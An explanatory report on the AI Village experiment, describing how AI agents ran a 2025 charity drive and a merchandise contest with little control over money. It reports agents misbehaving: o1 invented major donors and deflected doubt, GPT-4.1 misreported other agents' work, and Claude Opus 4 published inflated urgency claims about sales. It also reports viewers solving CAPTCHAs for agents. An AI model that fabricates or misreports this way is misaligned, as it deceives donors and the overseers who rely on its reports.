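# How AI agents in the Agent Village raised money for charity, sold merchandise and tried to buy things, 2025–2026

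## How the Agent Village works and who holds the money

The Agent Village, which its organisers now call the AI Village, is a public experiment in which AI models pursue open-ended goals together in the real world. Each model has its own computer with an internet connection, they share a group chat, and anyone can watch them through a website. The first goal, in April 2025, was to pick a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. The models raised $1,984. Since then they have run a second charity drive, opened merchandise stores and organised public events that needed venues and food.

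AI Digest runs the Village and a collection of interactive explainers and demonstrations of current AI systems. AI Digest is a project of Sage, a nonprofit that signs the Village's newsletter, AI Village (2026), as Sage Future Inc. In mid-2025 the team had three members, including Adam Binksmith and Shoshannah Tekofsky. Binksmith founded AI Digest and discussed the experiment on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The AI Village*. Tekofsky writes many of the reports on the experiment.

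The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher best known for forecasts of AI progress. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes his original proposal as a hundred agents, each with its own computer and its own goal, all streamed live. Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) dates the suggestion to August 2024 and explains what he hoped to get from it. In most tests of AI, somebody has already broken the problem into pieces, but models in the Village have to work out for themselves what a vague goal requires and which parts of it they can manage. They can also recruit humans to help, which most tests rule out. AI Digest started with four agents and one shared goal.

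### One agent's working loop

In the Agent Village, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acts on a computer and pursues a goal over many sessions. The model only takes in text and images and puts out text. The software around it, called scaffolding, gives it tools, a memory and a computer. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (June 2026) describes the loop.

The Village's server first sends the model a prompt describing its situation, its tools and the current goal, followed by the agent's memory file and the latest events (recent chat messages, the agent's last few actions and the reasoning it wrote as it took them). The model responds in a fixed format, choosing one tool from a menu. It might post a message to the group chat, click a point on the screen or type a line of text. The server carries out that instruction, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt that includes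 it, and the model chooses again.

Agents do their computer work in sessions, each with a short title. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, a profile of an Anthropic model that joined in June 2026, lists titles such as "Verify last note, archive, close the day". By early November this agent had been active for 790 hours and had taken 61,342 computer actions in 1,920 sessions, or about 32 actions a session and a little over one a minute. It posted about two chat messages an hour.

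Filling in a web form this way is laborious because the model has to give the coordinates of a box, check in the next screenshot whether the click landed, type, and check again. A missed click looks much like a broken page, and the agents of 2025 often mistook one for the other. During a week of debates in September 2025, they could not reproduce 48% of the software bugs they had reported, according to AI Digest's timeline of the Village. (The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies.) Google's Gemini models made enough mistakes of this kind that the organisers gave them a standing instruction to look up an element's coordinates before trying to click it.

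A model can only read so much text at once, and hours of screenshots and chat would soon exceed the limit. So after every 40 actions, the scaffolding prompts the agent to consolidate its memory. The agent writes down what it wants to keep from the session, the scaffolding adds the note to the end of the memory file, and a new session begins. When the file grows too long, the agent has to shorten it, though the organisers require that the new version not be drastically short. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, but agents can still lose information. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that at some point stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. Agents can partly make up for such losses with a search tool, which has another model read the chat transcript for a range of dates and answer a question about it.

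Forgetting is fairly easy to notice. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, Kozobarich worries more about what stays in an agent's memory. After several rewrites, the memory may keep a conclusion but lose the evidence and doubts behind it, and the agent then treats the conclusion as settled in its next session. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the agents, said, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

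An agent's notes can change meaning when it compresses its memory. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes a case from the spring of 2026. Gemini 3.1 had listed some threads on a social site for AI agents as not worth visiting, because the agents there were talking to themselves in circles. After it summarised its memory, with nothing else happening in between, the list had become a warning about threads that would cause "context collapse within the simulation". Similarly, an agent that misreads a donation total or an order count once may start the next day treating the wrong number as fact.

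It is unclear how much of the agents' clumsiness comes from the models and how much from the scaffolding. AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 on different scaffolding, based on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and noticed no major difference between the two over four months. This is some evidence that the scaffolding was not to blame, but the comparison was informal and covered only one model, much newer than the ones that ran the first charity drive. We therefore don't know whether those earlier agents would have managed better with other tools.

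### Hours, roster and the chat

The first four agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. They ran for about two hours a day. AI Digest replaced three of them within the first month as newer models came out, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed for the whole first fundraising drive. The running time rose to three hours a day on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October. In June 2026 Binksmith reported over 15 agents, still running four hours a day at a cost of roughly $10,000 a month. Later that year Kozobarich counted 27 agents running eight hours a day, and AI Village's updated FAQ also lists eight hours, from nine to five Pacific time.

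These figures matter when comparing goals, and AI Digest's own labels can be misleading. Its timeline lists 66 "agent hours" for the first charity drive. Tekofsky puts the footage from that drive at 60 hours, so the label must refer to the hours the Village was running. Counting each of the four agents' hours separately would give a total about four times larger.

The other big change was in who could speak to the agents. At the start, viewers could post in the group chat, and they posted a lot. They got stuck agents moving again, sent them on errands unrelated to the goal, and sometimes trolled them, and the organisers had to start moderating earlier than planned. Binksmith dates this open period from April to August 2025 and says that agents of that generation needed viewers' help to make progress. Later models could act on their own, so the organisers closed the chat to see what the agents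 would do without help.

The change was less clear-cut than those dates suggest. In mid-2025, an organiser replying to Kokotajlo's pitch already described an experiment with switching the chat off. The organiser expected that, without viewers to suggest it, the agents would be very unlikely to approach a venue such as Lighthaven, a conference centre they had contacted about their first event. On 16 July, when the merchandise contest ended, the organisers told the agents that the chat was open to viewers again, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*. The chat was therefore open for most of the spring and summer of 2025, with at least one gap.

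The agents still have contact with outsiders now that the chat is closed to the public. They browse the web and have email addresses, and people write to them. In 2026 one human observer could read the agents' chat but not post in it, and Claude Fable 5 passed her questions and feedback on to dozens of other agents. The organisers also still message the agents, though seldom. Binksmith describes an opening message for each goal and between one and four steering messages over the week.

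### Asking for money and holding it

One organiser wrote under Kokotajlo's pitch that "Make as much money as possible" was a leading candidate for the first goal, but that they chose charity because the agents had no bank accounts. Opening accounts would have been awkward because the agents' screens are livestreamed and their memories are public, so account details could leak through either. The organiser thought the agents were very prone to leaking them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had just tweeted its own Twitter password and lost the account. Kokotajlo wanted the agents to have "bank accounts of sorts", into which viewers or customers could pay tips and from which an agent could buy computing time or perhaps pay people. He thought the constant recording would make mischief difficult. Binksmith had also raised access to money in *Introducing the AI Village* at the launch in April 2025, but only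 as something to try later, perhaps with bounties from viewers.

A person who runs a fundraiser or a shop can usually ask for money, receive it, hold it and spend it. The agents could ask for money but had very little ability to receive, hold or spend it.

The agents could ask people for money from the first week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a page on the fundraising site JustGiving and a Twitter account to promote it, and in the later contest the agents wrote their own product listings and set their own prices. The organisers have since restricted how agents contact people. They found that agents tended to overestimate how valuable their messages were to recipients, so an agent must now submit the recipient and the text for approval before it contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for humans. Replies to people who wrote first and messages to AIs outside the Village are exempt. During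 the second charity drive, in April 2026, gemini-3-1-pro told readers of a programmers' site in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the agents were working under a strict rule against unsolicited outreach.

The agents could raise money without holding it, because a fundraising page can send donations directly to a charity. JustGiving can send them to either the charity or the fundraiser's own bank account, and the agents, who had no bank accounts, could use only the first option. The 2026 drive used a similar service, Every.org, which passed gifts to Doctors Without Borders. In AI Village's *AI Agents Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, the agents told donors that they "don't touch the money" and only watched the total update.

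The stores used print-on-demand services, which make and ship an item only after a customer orders it. The seller uploads a design and sets a price. The service collects the buyer's payment and deducts its own costs, and the rest is the seller's profit. Most of the 2025 contest ran on Printful, and Claude Fable 5's store in 2026 used a competitor, Fourthwall. OpenRefine (2025), a software project, chose Fourthwall for its own shop partly because it needs no stock bought in advance and handles shipping and sales taxes worldwide. An agent using such a service therefore has almost no need to handle goods or cash. The agents could log in to their seller accounts to see orders and change prices, but that access doesn't determine who collects the proceeds. When the contest ended, an organiser went through the Printful accounts, announced each store's profit and told the agents to do as they pleased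 with the stores. Neither the announcement nor AI Digest's profile of Claude Fable 5 identifies who receives the profits.

To open a payout account, though, an agent has to use the details of a person or an organisation. Companies that pay out money generally require a legal name, an address and a bank account, and often an identity document, and a language model has none of these. Websites often begin with a simpler check, a CAPTCHA, which is meant to admit humans and stop bots and which a willing stranger can solve in a few seconds. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that viewers solved some of these for the Claude models, at their request, in the 2025 contest.

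The agents most clearly lacked custody, which here means the power to hold money. The organiser's remark about bank accounts establishes this for 2025. The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Binksmith's list of what each agent gets includes a Linux computer, a Google account, a GitHub account for storing code and access to a service for putting websites online, but no bank account or payment card. The agents' spending was also restricted. The contest rules gave them no money for paid advertising, and when OpenAI's o3 tried to buy something from its own store just before the deadline, it could not get payment details in time.

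During the 2026 charity drive, the agents summed up the arrangement in a motto, "Verify the rails, not the custodians." It meant that donors should check the route their money takes, since they have no good way to check an AI agent's character. This is sound advice about theft, because an agent that never holds a donation cannot steal it. It protects donors less against false statements. The agents still wrote the fundraising pages and reported the totals, which they knew only from reading web pages and from their own notes.

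## The first charity drive, April and May 2025

On 2 April 2025 the organisers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The drive ended on 9 May. In total, 26 supporters gave $1,984 to two charities, about 28% of the agents' $7,000 goal. The fundraising site's records confirm the total. The agents' contribution to it is harder to determine, because viewers could talk to the agents, help or distract them, and donate.

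### Choosing a charity

The agents started by searching the web and writing up their findings in Google Docs, and o1 made a spreadsheet to compare charities, as Binksmith reported after the first week. They had different ideas about which charities to support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a Forbes list of the charities that receive the most private donations, with Feeding America, Good360 and St. Jude at the top, according to AI Digest's profile *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. GPT-4o preferred the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's profile *GPT-4o*. o1 turned to GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with each dollar, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also read GiveWell's recommendations.

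The agents chose one of those recommendations, Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children in Africa and Asia to prevent blindness and deaths. o1 argued mainly that the programme saves a life for about $3,500, as quoted in AI Digest's *o1*. The organisers' instruction did not mention cost-effectiveness, so that criterion came from the agents or from viewers advising them. GPT-4o missed much of the discussion while it spent hours of the first day trying to share a Google Doc with the others, entering their email addresses one at a time.

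Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories in these profiles too, and they contain clear errors. GPT-4o's profile, for example, describes the agent as still working on Day 190, although it left the Village after 12 days. The profiles also reproduce some of each agent's messages, the titles of its latest computer sessions and part of its last memory file. These are better evidence, at least of what an agent believed at the time.

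### Two fundraising pages

Both Claude models tried to open a page on JustGiving at the same time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got its page online, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stopped by a CAPTCHA with an "I'm not a robot" box. Viewers urged it to tick the box and told it that the decision was its own. It tried several times and concluded each time that it could not complete the check, according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Tekofsky describes the Claude models as refusing to tick such boxes, so it is unclear whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unable or unwilling to pass the test.

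The agent asked for $3,500 on the JustGiving page, *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International*, and described the sum as "enough to potentially save one child's life". It wrote the appeal in the first person, and the name Claude Sonnet was the only thing in the text that identified the fundraiser as an AI.

Cross-border donation restrictions prevented supporters in the European Union from giving to this page, so the agents opened a second one for them on JustGiving, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*. This time they introduced themselves as a "team of AI agents". The money was for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives young children preventive drugs during the months when malaria spreads most. The agents again put the cost of saving a life at about $3,500 and set the same target, bringing the combined target to $7,000.

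The second page was also useful outside the EU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes list the page's first four gifts as £20, £100, $40 and €50. The two gifts in pounds made up more than half of the total value of the four.

JustGiving added a notice to the second page, warning donors that Malaria Consortium had not consented to the appeal or reviewed the text, and that the charity could spend the money as it saw fit, whatever the fundraiser had promised. The warning was sensible, because the agents got some details wrong. They told donors that 100% of each gift would go directly to the charity's work, although JustGiving states on the same page that charities pay it a small fee. In an appeal on the last day of the drive, they wrote that $100 could protect about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency. They also wrote there that the supplements cost about $1 per child per year, so the figure should have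 been about 100 children. They had apparently divided $100 by $1.50, their figure for one cycle of the malaria drugs.

### How the money came in

The agents' notes and the organisers' reports give the total at several points during the drive.

| Date (2025) | Combined total | Helen Keller International | Malaria Consortium | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 April | $300 | – | – | Binksmith's report |
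| About 14 April | $355 | – | – | GPT-4o's last memory file |
| About 15 April | $400 | – | – | o1's last memory file |
| 23 April | $1,704 | $1,451 | $253 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes, added up |
| 9 May | $1,983 | $1,481 | $502 | JustGiving |

The final amounts on JustGiving are $1,481.00 and $502.26. The agents rounded the second up to $503, which gives the usual total of $1,984. In 2026, another group of agents at first thought the 2025 total was $232, until gemini-3-1-pro corrected the mistake in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*.

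The agents also made mistakes about the total during the drive. On 23 April Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded $1,451 for one charity and $253.17 for the other, which add up to $1,704, but it gave the combined total as $1,678. It also listed three supporters for Malaria Consortium on one line and four on another. The missing $26 is about what £20 was worth that month, and one of the four gifts was an anonymous £20, so the agent probably updated some figures when that gift arrived but not others. It made these mistakes even though it spent most of its final sessions that day checking donations, including one specifically about gifts in pounds.

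If o1's figure was up to date, donors gave about $1,300, roughly two thirds of the final total, between 15 and 23 April. Giving then slowed sharply. Over the last 16 days, one more supporter gave $30 to Helen Keller International and five more gave about $249 in total to Malaria Consortium. By then the organisers had replaced o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the more capable o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the stronger team raised only about 14% of the money.

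The exact shape of this curve means little, because there were so few donors that one or two generous people could account for much of the April surge. The average gift was about $76. The 17 supporters of Helen Keller International gave an average of $87 each, and the nine supporters of Malaria Consortium gave $56.

Helen Keller International's page raised 42% of its target and Malaria Consortium's raised 14%. Together the gifts came to 57% of the $3,500 that the agents quoted as the cost of saving a life. If that figure, an average over a large programme, is right, the drive had roughly an even chance of preventing one death.

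### What each agent contributed

The agents divided the publicity work by website. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took Twitter, o1 was to handle Reddit, and other agents were to cover other platforms. Tekofsky found that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a working campaign going.

She also considers Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly the best performer. It opened the first JustGiving page, ran the Twitter account, held a public question-and-answer session there, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping others do the most good.) It was slow even at the things it did well. When somebody asked for a Twitter update, it could spend three computer sessions writing plans for it before posting anything.

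The campaign reached few people. The Twitter account had 177 followers on 23 April. The agents' last-day appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum still had no upvotes three weeks later, and one reader had replied advising people not to donate through JustGiving.

o1's plan for Reddit was reasonable. Many of the site's communities don't let newcomers post until they have earned "karma", the points a user gets when others approve of their comments, so o1 set out to earn some by commenting. It needed five attempts to post one comment, in which it thanked people in a thread that had compared it favourably with another OpenAI model. Reddit then suspended the account for being a bot. The site's security system also blocked GPT-4o every time it tried to get in, so the agents had little prospect of reaching people there however well they wrote.

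o1 also spent six days trying to send one email with a press release attached. It entered the wrong recipient, then fixed that and lost the subject line. It attached the wrong type of file, and it opened the window for inserting photos when it wanted the one for attachments. When it wrote to the Swiss newspaper Blick, Gmail kept treating the subject line as part of the address. After each session o1 reported that it had not sent the email yet.

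Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most active of the departing agents but achieved the least. It took 149 computer actions an hour by AI Digest's count, about twice o1's rate. By the eighth day it had written strategic action plans, a donor tracking system, a social media schedule and a re-evaluation of the goal. From about the thirteenth day it was stuck on its own press release. It repeatedly announced, in nearly the same words, that it had finished a draft, and it continued even after noticing the repetition. When a viewer asked if it would like an upgrade to Claude 3.7, it declined and promised to do better. The organisers replaced it the day after its final round of donation checks.

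GPT-4o kept using the agents' pause function on itself, first for a few seconds and then for a minute. One day it paused itself for 12 hours as soon as the Village went live. The organisers never found out why. As a result of the pauses, GPT-4o was active for 18 hours over 12 days, compared with 30 hours over 13 days for o1. When it was active, it often opened a drawing program while looking for its email.

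GPT-4o spent days trying to set up a Phantom wallet so that the team could accept cryptocurrency, but never got past the screen for creating a PIN. It then installed a different wallet, MetaMask, and went no further. Opening such a wallet requires no bank account or identity document, and whoever has the keys controls the money in it. If GPT-4o had set one up and publicised it, an agent could have held donations directly, which JustGiving didn't allow.

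GPT-4.1, one of the replacements, copied out donors' comments, updated spreadsheets and wrote many documents that nobody used. It also misreported what the other agents had done and abandoned tasks it had taken on, such as creating a Twitter account. Over its whole stay, which continued after the drive, it agreed to 96% of the other agents' requests and carried out 75%, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4.1*. The organisers had replaced GPT-4o partly because it slept too much, but they eventually asked GPT-4.1 to go to sleep.

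o3 specialised in images and made some for the campaign with Canva and ChatGPT, though it had trouble getting them to the other agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined on 24 April, solved that problem for one banner by uploading it to the file-sharing service LimeWire.

### Coordination

File sharing was probably the team's worst practical problem. The agents wrote most things in Google Docs and regularly failed to give one another access. GPT-4.1 tried the same broken link about 40 times over several days and logged each failure. o1 spent one of its last sessions trying to fix the sharing settings for it.

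The agents also duplicated work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 all spent time checking or recording donations. One agent could have done this in a few minutes a day, because the drive had 26 donors in more than five weeks and JustGiving showed the running total on each page.

The agents rarely asked one another to do things. AI Digest counted the times one agent directed another, and found one request by o1 and one to o1 during o1's 13 days, and none by or to GPT-4o. The count must miss some requests, since o1 wrote that it was waiting for both Claude models to finish their research on another donation platform. Even so, the agents seem to have worked mostly in parallel, each telling the group what it was doing.

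A misunderstanding may have made this worse. The agents had believed for weeks that they were all using the same computer. They discovered on Day 35, with three days to go, that each had its own. On Day 34, GPT-4.1 had refused to touch a folder of email drafts because o3 had marked it "LOCKED", and had posted nearly the same message about this more than 40 times in half an hour. Agents who believed they shared a machine might worry about who controlled it, though nobody has shown that this caused the episode.

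### Invented donors and an invented address

The agents sometimes made things up and stated them as fact. In the most serious case, o1 mentioned "major donors" who did not exist. When Binksmith pressed it in the chat about these donors and the fundraising strategy, o1 said it had in mind a family foundation working on global health and three philanthropists who had previously supported Helen Keller International. When people doubted this, it added, "I'm not at liberty to confirm or deny any specific identities just yet."

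The reply is worse than a simple mistake because o1 responded to doubt by making the story harder to check. A real fundraiser might keep a donor's name confidential, so a manager could have believed the answer and planned around money that was never going to arrive. The people in the chat were sceptical, and there is no sign that anyone gave or withheld a donation because of the reply.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, reasoning that thanks encourage people to give again. It opened Gmail, wrote the whole message and then made up an address to send it to. When the email failed, it treated the failure as a technical fault to debug, until a human explained that the address wasn't real. Tekofsky cites this as an example of how poorly the agents understood their own situation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet never considered whether it could email the donors at all.

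GPT-4o had made the same oversight in a plan to reward donors when the total reached certain amounts. The plan offered social media shout-outs at $500, personalised emails at $1,000 and virtual meetings at $2,500. According to GPT-4o's notes, the team published these incentives on the Effective Altruism Forum. The drive passed $1,000 in the second half of April. If the agents had no way of getting donors' addresses, as the thank-you email suggests, they could not send the personalised emails they had promised.

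The fabrications did not affect the donation totals. JustGiving lets a page's owner add gifts collected offline, such as cash, so an agent that believed its invented major donors were real could have entered their gifts and raised the displayed total. Both of the agents' pages show zero offline donations.

### Who brought in the donations

The organisers, AI Village, wrote that the 2025 donations came mainly from people watching the agents' progress. They were explaining why a second drive in 2026 raised only $510. Fewer people followed that drive, and those who did could no longer join in the chat.

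The surviving donor records fit this account. The chat gave viewers names made of an adjective and an animal, such as GrandPorpoise and FunnyMeadowlark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of the first four gifts to Malaria Consortium includes two donors with such names, ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan. Four gifts are a small sample, but at least half of them seem to have come from people in the chat, and the only two messages, "Good job Claude!" from HorribleSwan and "Good work, agents!" from another donor, praised the agents rather than the charity. A viewer called ConvincingLark also offered to match other people's donations up to a small limit.

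AI Digest's timeline of the Village instead attributes the money to creative Twitter campaigns and direct outreach. The model that wrote the summary may have relied on the agents' many reports of their own activity. The timing gives the outreach explanation some support, because the question session on Twitter took place on 14 April, just before the busiest week for donations. But o1 still gave the total as $400 when it listed the session among the team's completed work, so any effect was not immediate. Twitter may also have brought in people who then became viewers, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

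Viewers and organisers also helped the agents with their work. One viewer suggested the Twitter account's profile picture, which showed four AI agents in the style of the Studio Ghibli films. A human named Zak talked Claude 3.5 Sonnet through sharing a document, telling it to enter only the email addresses. The agents could also email the organisers for help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so when Reddit suspended o1's account. The agents spent so much time on documents, progress trackers and reports that the organisers had to urge them to do something else.

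Viewers also took up the agents' time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made versions of the arcade game Arkanoid at their request, Gemini 2.5 Pro tutored someone in mathematics in Spanish, and GPT-4o tried to download a Pokémon emulator. Someone briefly got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to investigate the connection between effective altruism (EA) and the video game publisher EA Sports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned down some requests, including one to play Arkanoid and others to write controversial tweets. The viewers' help probably outweighed the distraction because the agents got stuck so often, but nobody has measured this.

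The second JustGiving page is the strongest reason to give the agents some credit. They noticed that some people could not donate to Helen Keller International and opened another page, which brought in a quarter of the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first page also mattered, because viewers needed somewhere to donate. Neither page required much fundraising skill, and none of the agents' hundreds of other computer sessions is linked to a comparable result.

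One critic of the experiment calculated that each agent raised $8.27 an hour, based on four agents working two hours a day for 30 days, or 240 agent-hours. (With the timeline's figure of 66 hours for the whole drive, it would be about $7.50.) The critic added that the agents had needed human moderators, had wasted much of their own time and had probably used resources worth more than they raised, and that some donors might have given out of pity. The critic concluded that professional fundraisers don't need to worry about AI replacing them any time soon.

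The hourly figure shows how small the sum was, but the record doesn't support the inference that more work brought in more money. Donations slowed after 23 April while the agents kept working the same hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could probably have stopped work after the first week without changing the total.

The critic was right about the cost. An organiser estimated that running the models and their computers cost about $3,700 a month, not including development work. At that rate the 38 days cost around $4,700, or more than two dollars for every dollar raised. The organiser replied that the experiment was meant to find out how well AI agents could raise money, not to show that they were an efficient way to do it, and thought they had done surprisingly well. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not rebut the critic's assessment of the agents as fundraisers.

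Whether donors gave out of pity is harder to assess. Another reader asked how much of the money came from people who found it funny that bots were fundraising, and how much anonymous humans could have raised in the same way. The organiser replied that the team had not asked donors for their reasons, and declined to guess. AI Village's later statement about who gave therefore doesn't establish their motives.

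The organiser saw arguments both that being AI helped the agents raise money and that it hurt. Anonymous humans might have attracted fewer donations because they would have been less remarkable. But some people dislike bots, and websites suspend them. Agents that pretended to be human could have got past more bot checks and written more sympathetic appeals, though the Village's agents generally told people they were AI.

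Some of the money might also have gone to similar charities without the drive. The agents chose causes that GiveWell recommends and advertised them on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already give to such causes. A donor who moved a planned gift to the agents' page would have raised the agents' total without increasing what charities received overall.

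## The merchandise contest, June and July 2025

On 26 June 2025 the organisers had the agents compete against one another for the first time. Each agent had to create its own merchandise store, and the one that made the most profit would win. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained from the charity drive, and Claude Opus 4, a newer Anthropic model, had joined in May. The contest ended at 1 pm Pacific time on 15 July, and Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126.

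The Village still ran for two hours each weekday. AI Digest lists 31 hours for the whole contest, so each agent had less than a normal working week to set up a shop and find customers. In the charity drive, all the agents had promoted the same pages, which made it hard to tell who had brought in the money. Separate stores made it easier to compare the agents, but not to tell why people bought from them.

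### From sign-up to first sale

To sell through a print-on-demand service, a seller opens an account, names a store, uploads a design, picks a product and its sizes, sets a price and publishes the listing, and then has to find customers.

The agents needed human help to open their accounts, so the organisers let them use Binksmith's details wherever a site required a verified person. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained this in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, its account of the contest, which the organisers published with corrections. Binksmith mentions that some agents signed in to Printful with their Google accounts.

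Both Claude models immediately chose Printful and asked viewers to solve the CAPTCHAs. Gemini 2.5 Pro first compared Printful with a rival, Printify, which offered higher margins. It chose Printful because the company made its products in-house, so their quality was likely to be more consistent. o3 tried a third service, Redbubble, but got stuck on a CAPTCHA that required finding a toy aeroplane in a series of claw machine images. It eventually opened a store on Printful around 8 July, with six working days left in the contest.

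Claude Opus 4 then got stuck naming its store. It clicked the "Create store" button for more than 75 minutes, looked for faults in the browser's developer console and tried other platforms. On 30 June a viewer called paleink pointed out that the button worked but the name was too long. Claude Opus 4 shortened the name to "AIV Store", published a product and reported its first sale, of some stickers, little more than an hour later, according to AI Digest.

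Most of the agents' T-shirts came in only one size, and none of the agents noticed until the contest was over. Printful's form has a separate button for each size from XS to 5XL, and the agents had not understood that they needed to click every size they wanted to offer. A viewer called RadicalWasp bought an XS shirt, the only size available, and it was too small to wear. AI Digest reports that when Claude Opus 4 tried to correct one of its shirts, it saved only the 5XL.

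Pricing also caused a problem, because Printful does not let a seller charge less than an item costs to make. The day after the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro entered a price below that cost, found that the "Continue" button did nothing, and emailed the organisers to report a critical fault. Again, paleink worked out what had happened.

The form was unclear in each of these cases, and a human seller might have had trouble with it too, but would probably have tried a shorter name or a higher price before concluding that the website was broken. Some of the agents also had trouble clicking accurately. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution, in an interview published as the contest was starting, that Claude models were good at judging positions on a screen, while older models from other companies often missed what they were trying to click. The organisers had given the non-Claude agents a function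 that returned the coordinates of a button they described. The difference in accuracy may help explain why the two Claude models had working stores first.

### Invented market news

Viewers could still post in the chat when the contest began, and on the second day they filled it with invented market news. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears by 35%, and that goldfish had risen 9,872%. One announced that the European Union had banned squirrel merchandise after an eavesdropping scandal. Some posted under names such as POTUS_live and SEC Squirrel.

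Gemini 2.5 Pro was planning a picture of a neural network opening like a flower when a user called BearSquirrel told the agents that squirrels had fallen and Japanese bears had risen. Nine minutes later it was designing a bear in the style of ukiyo-e, or Japanese woodblock prints. The chat moved on to goldfish two minutes after that, but Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the bears because it still believed in the subsidy. It later wrote that "adapting to clear market demand was the only logical move."

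Claude 3.7 Sonnet also responded, with a design for an "AI Village Squirrel Squad" shirt, but according to the organisers, only Gemini 2.5 Pro sold anything based on the reports. Claude Opus 4 and o3 seem to have continued with their own plans, although AI Digest's summary describes the agents in general as believing the numbers.

The agents had good reasons to doubt the reports, which came without sources, and the supposed market reversed within half an hour. Any agent could have searched the web for the decree. But believing the reports carried little financial risk, because a print-on-demand seller buys no stock. Gemini 2.5 Pro risked only the time it took to draw a bear, while a shop that had ordered 500 bear shirts in advance would have lost much more.

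The bear may even have been the better product, since the people making the jokes were watching the contest and some of them might have bought a shirt that referred to a joke. Nobody tested this by offering the neural network flower alongside it.

Claude Opus 4 also took up a viewer's suggestion that it adopt the persona of a "dark overlord". For days it wrote in the group chat about its villainous empire and its minions, often cackling. Binksmith eventually asked it to stop.

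### The switch to agent-only chat

The organisers then closed the chat to viewers. They wanted to see which strategies the agents would choose without human advice and how well they would carry them out.

The chat reopened on 16 July, but the date it closed is less certain. The organisers place the closure soon after the invented market news of 27 June, in their notes on Gemini 2.5 Pro's article. The chat must still have been open on 30 June, when paleink explained the problem with the store name. The organisers also write that Claude Opus 4 began its villain act only after Gemini 2.5 Pro had opened a store, 13 days before the end (2 or 3 July). A viewer had suggested the act, so by this account the chat was open until about then. AI Digest's timeline dates the suggestion slightly earlier, to around 30 June.

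The first days of July are therefore the most likely date, and the chat stayed closed for about two weeks. Researchers could check this in the full chat record, which the organisers offer through AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset*.

After the chat closed, viewers could still watch the agents and buy from them, as at least RadicalWasp did, and organisers still stepped in when an agent was badly stuck. Viewers had invented the squirrel boom, but their messages could no longer easily explain any false claims the agents made. Most of the dubious statements in the rest of the contest came from the agents themselves.

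### Selling without an advertising budget

On 3 July the organisers clarified that the agents were competing individually and had no money for advertising. The agents had spent part of the first week on troubleshooting guides and shared folders, as they had during earlier goals, and now they turned to publicity.

Claude Opus 4 found Telegraph, a website where anyone can publish an article immediately without verifying an email address, and published more than 25 articles there. Claude's notes from September list an "internal restriction" against creating social media accounts. If it was already following that rule in July, Telegraph would have been one of the few places where it could publish.

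The articles relied heavily on urgency. One called order number 20 the most important purchase in the history of the Village. Another said that 47% of orders arrived during an "Evening Rush Hour" between 5:42 and 7:51 pm. A third reported nine orders in one hour and warned that the discount behind them could end at any second. Claude Opus 4 also promoted the discount codes FINAL5 and FLASH20, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*.

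These figures are unreliable because Claude Opus 4 was misreading its order page. The store received 24 orders in the entire contest, so nine in one hour would have been more than a third of them. Even if the counts had been correct, there were too few orders to show when customers generally preferred to shop.

Any evening rush in orders may have reflected when viewers were watching more than the time of day. The Village ran from 11 am to 1 pm Pacific time, which is 6 to 8 pm in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the time zone many servers use. If Claude Opus 4 was reading times in UTC, its rush hour was almost exactly the period when viewers could watch the agents at work. No public correction of either the rush-hour claim or the nine orders is known.

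Discounts were also risky in a contest decided by profit. Suppose a shirt costs $14 to make and sells for $20. A 20% discount takes $4 off the price and cuts the profit on each shirt from $6 to $2, so the seller has to sell three times as many to earn the same amount.

AI Digest attributes Claude Opus 4's victory to the volume of its articles and to an early surge of customers. The early surge has better support as an explanation. The first sale came on 30 June, before the Telegraph campaign, and nobody has published figures on how many people read the articles or bought something afterwards. Most readers who followed a link would have found a shirt available in only one size.

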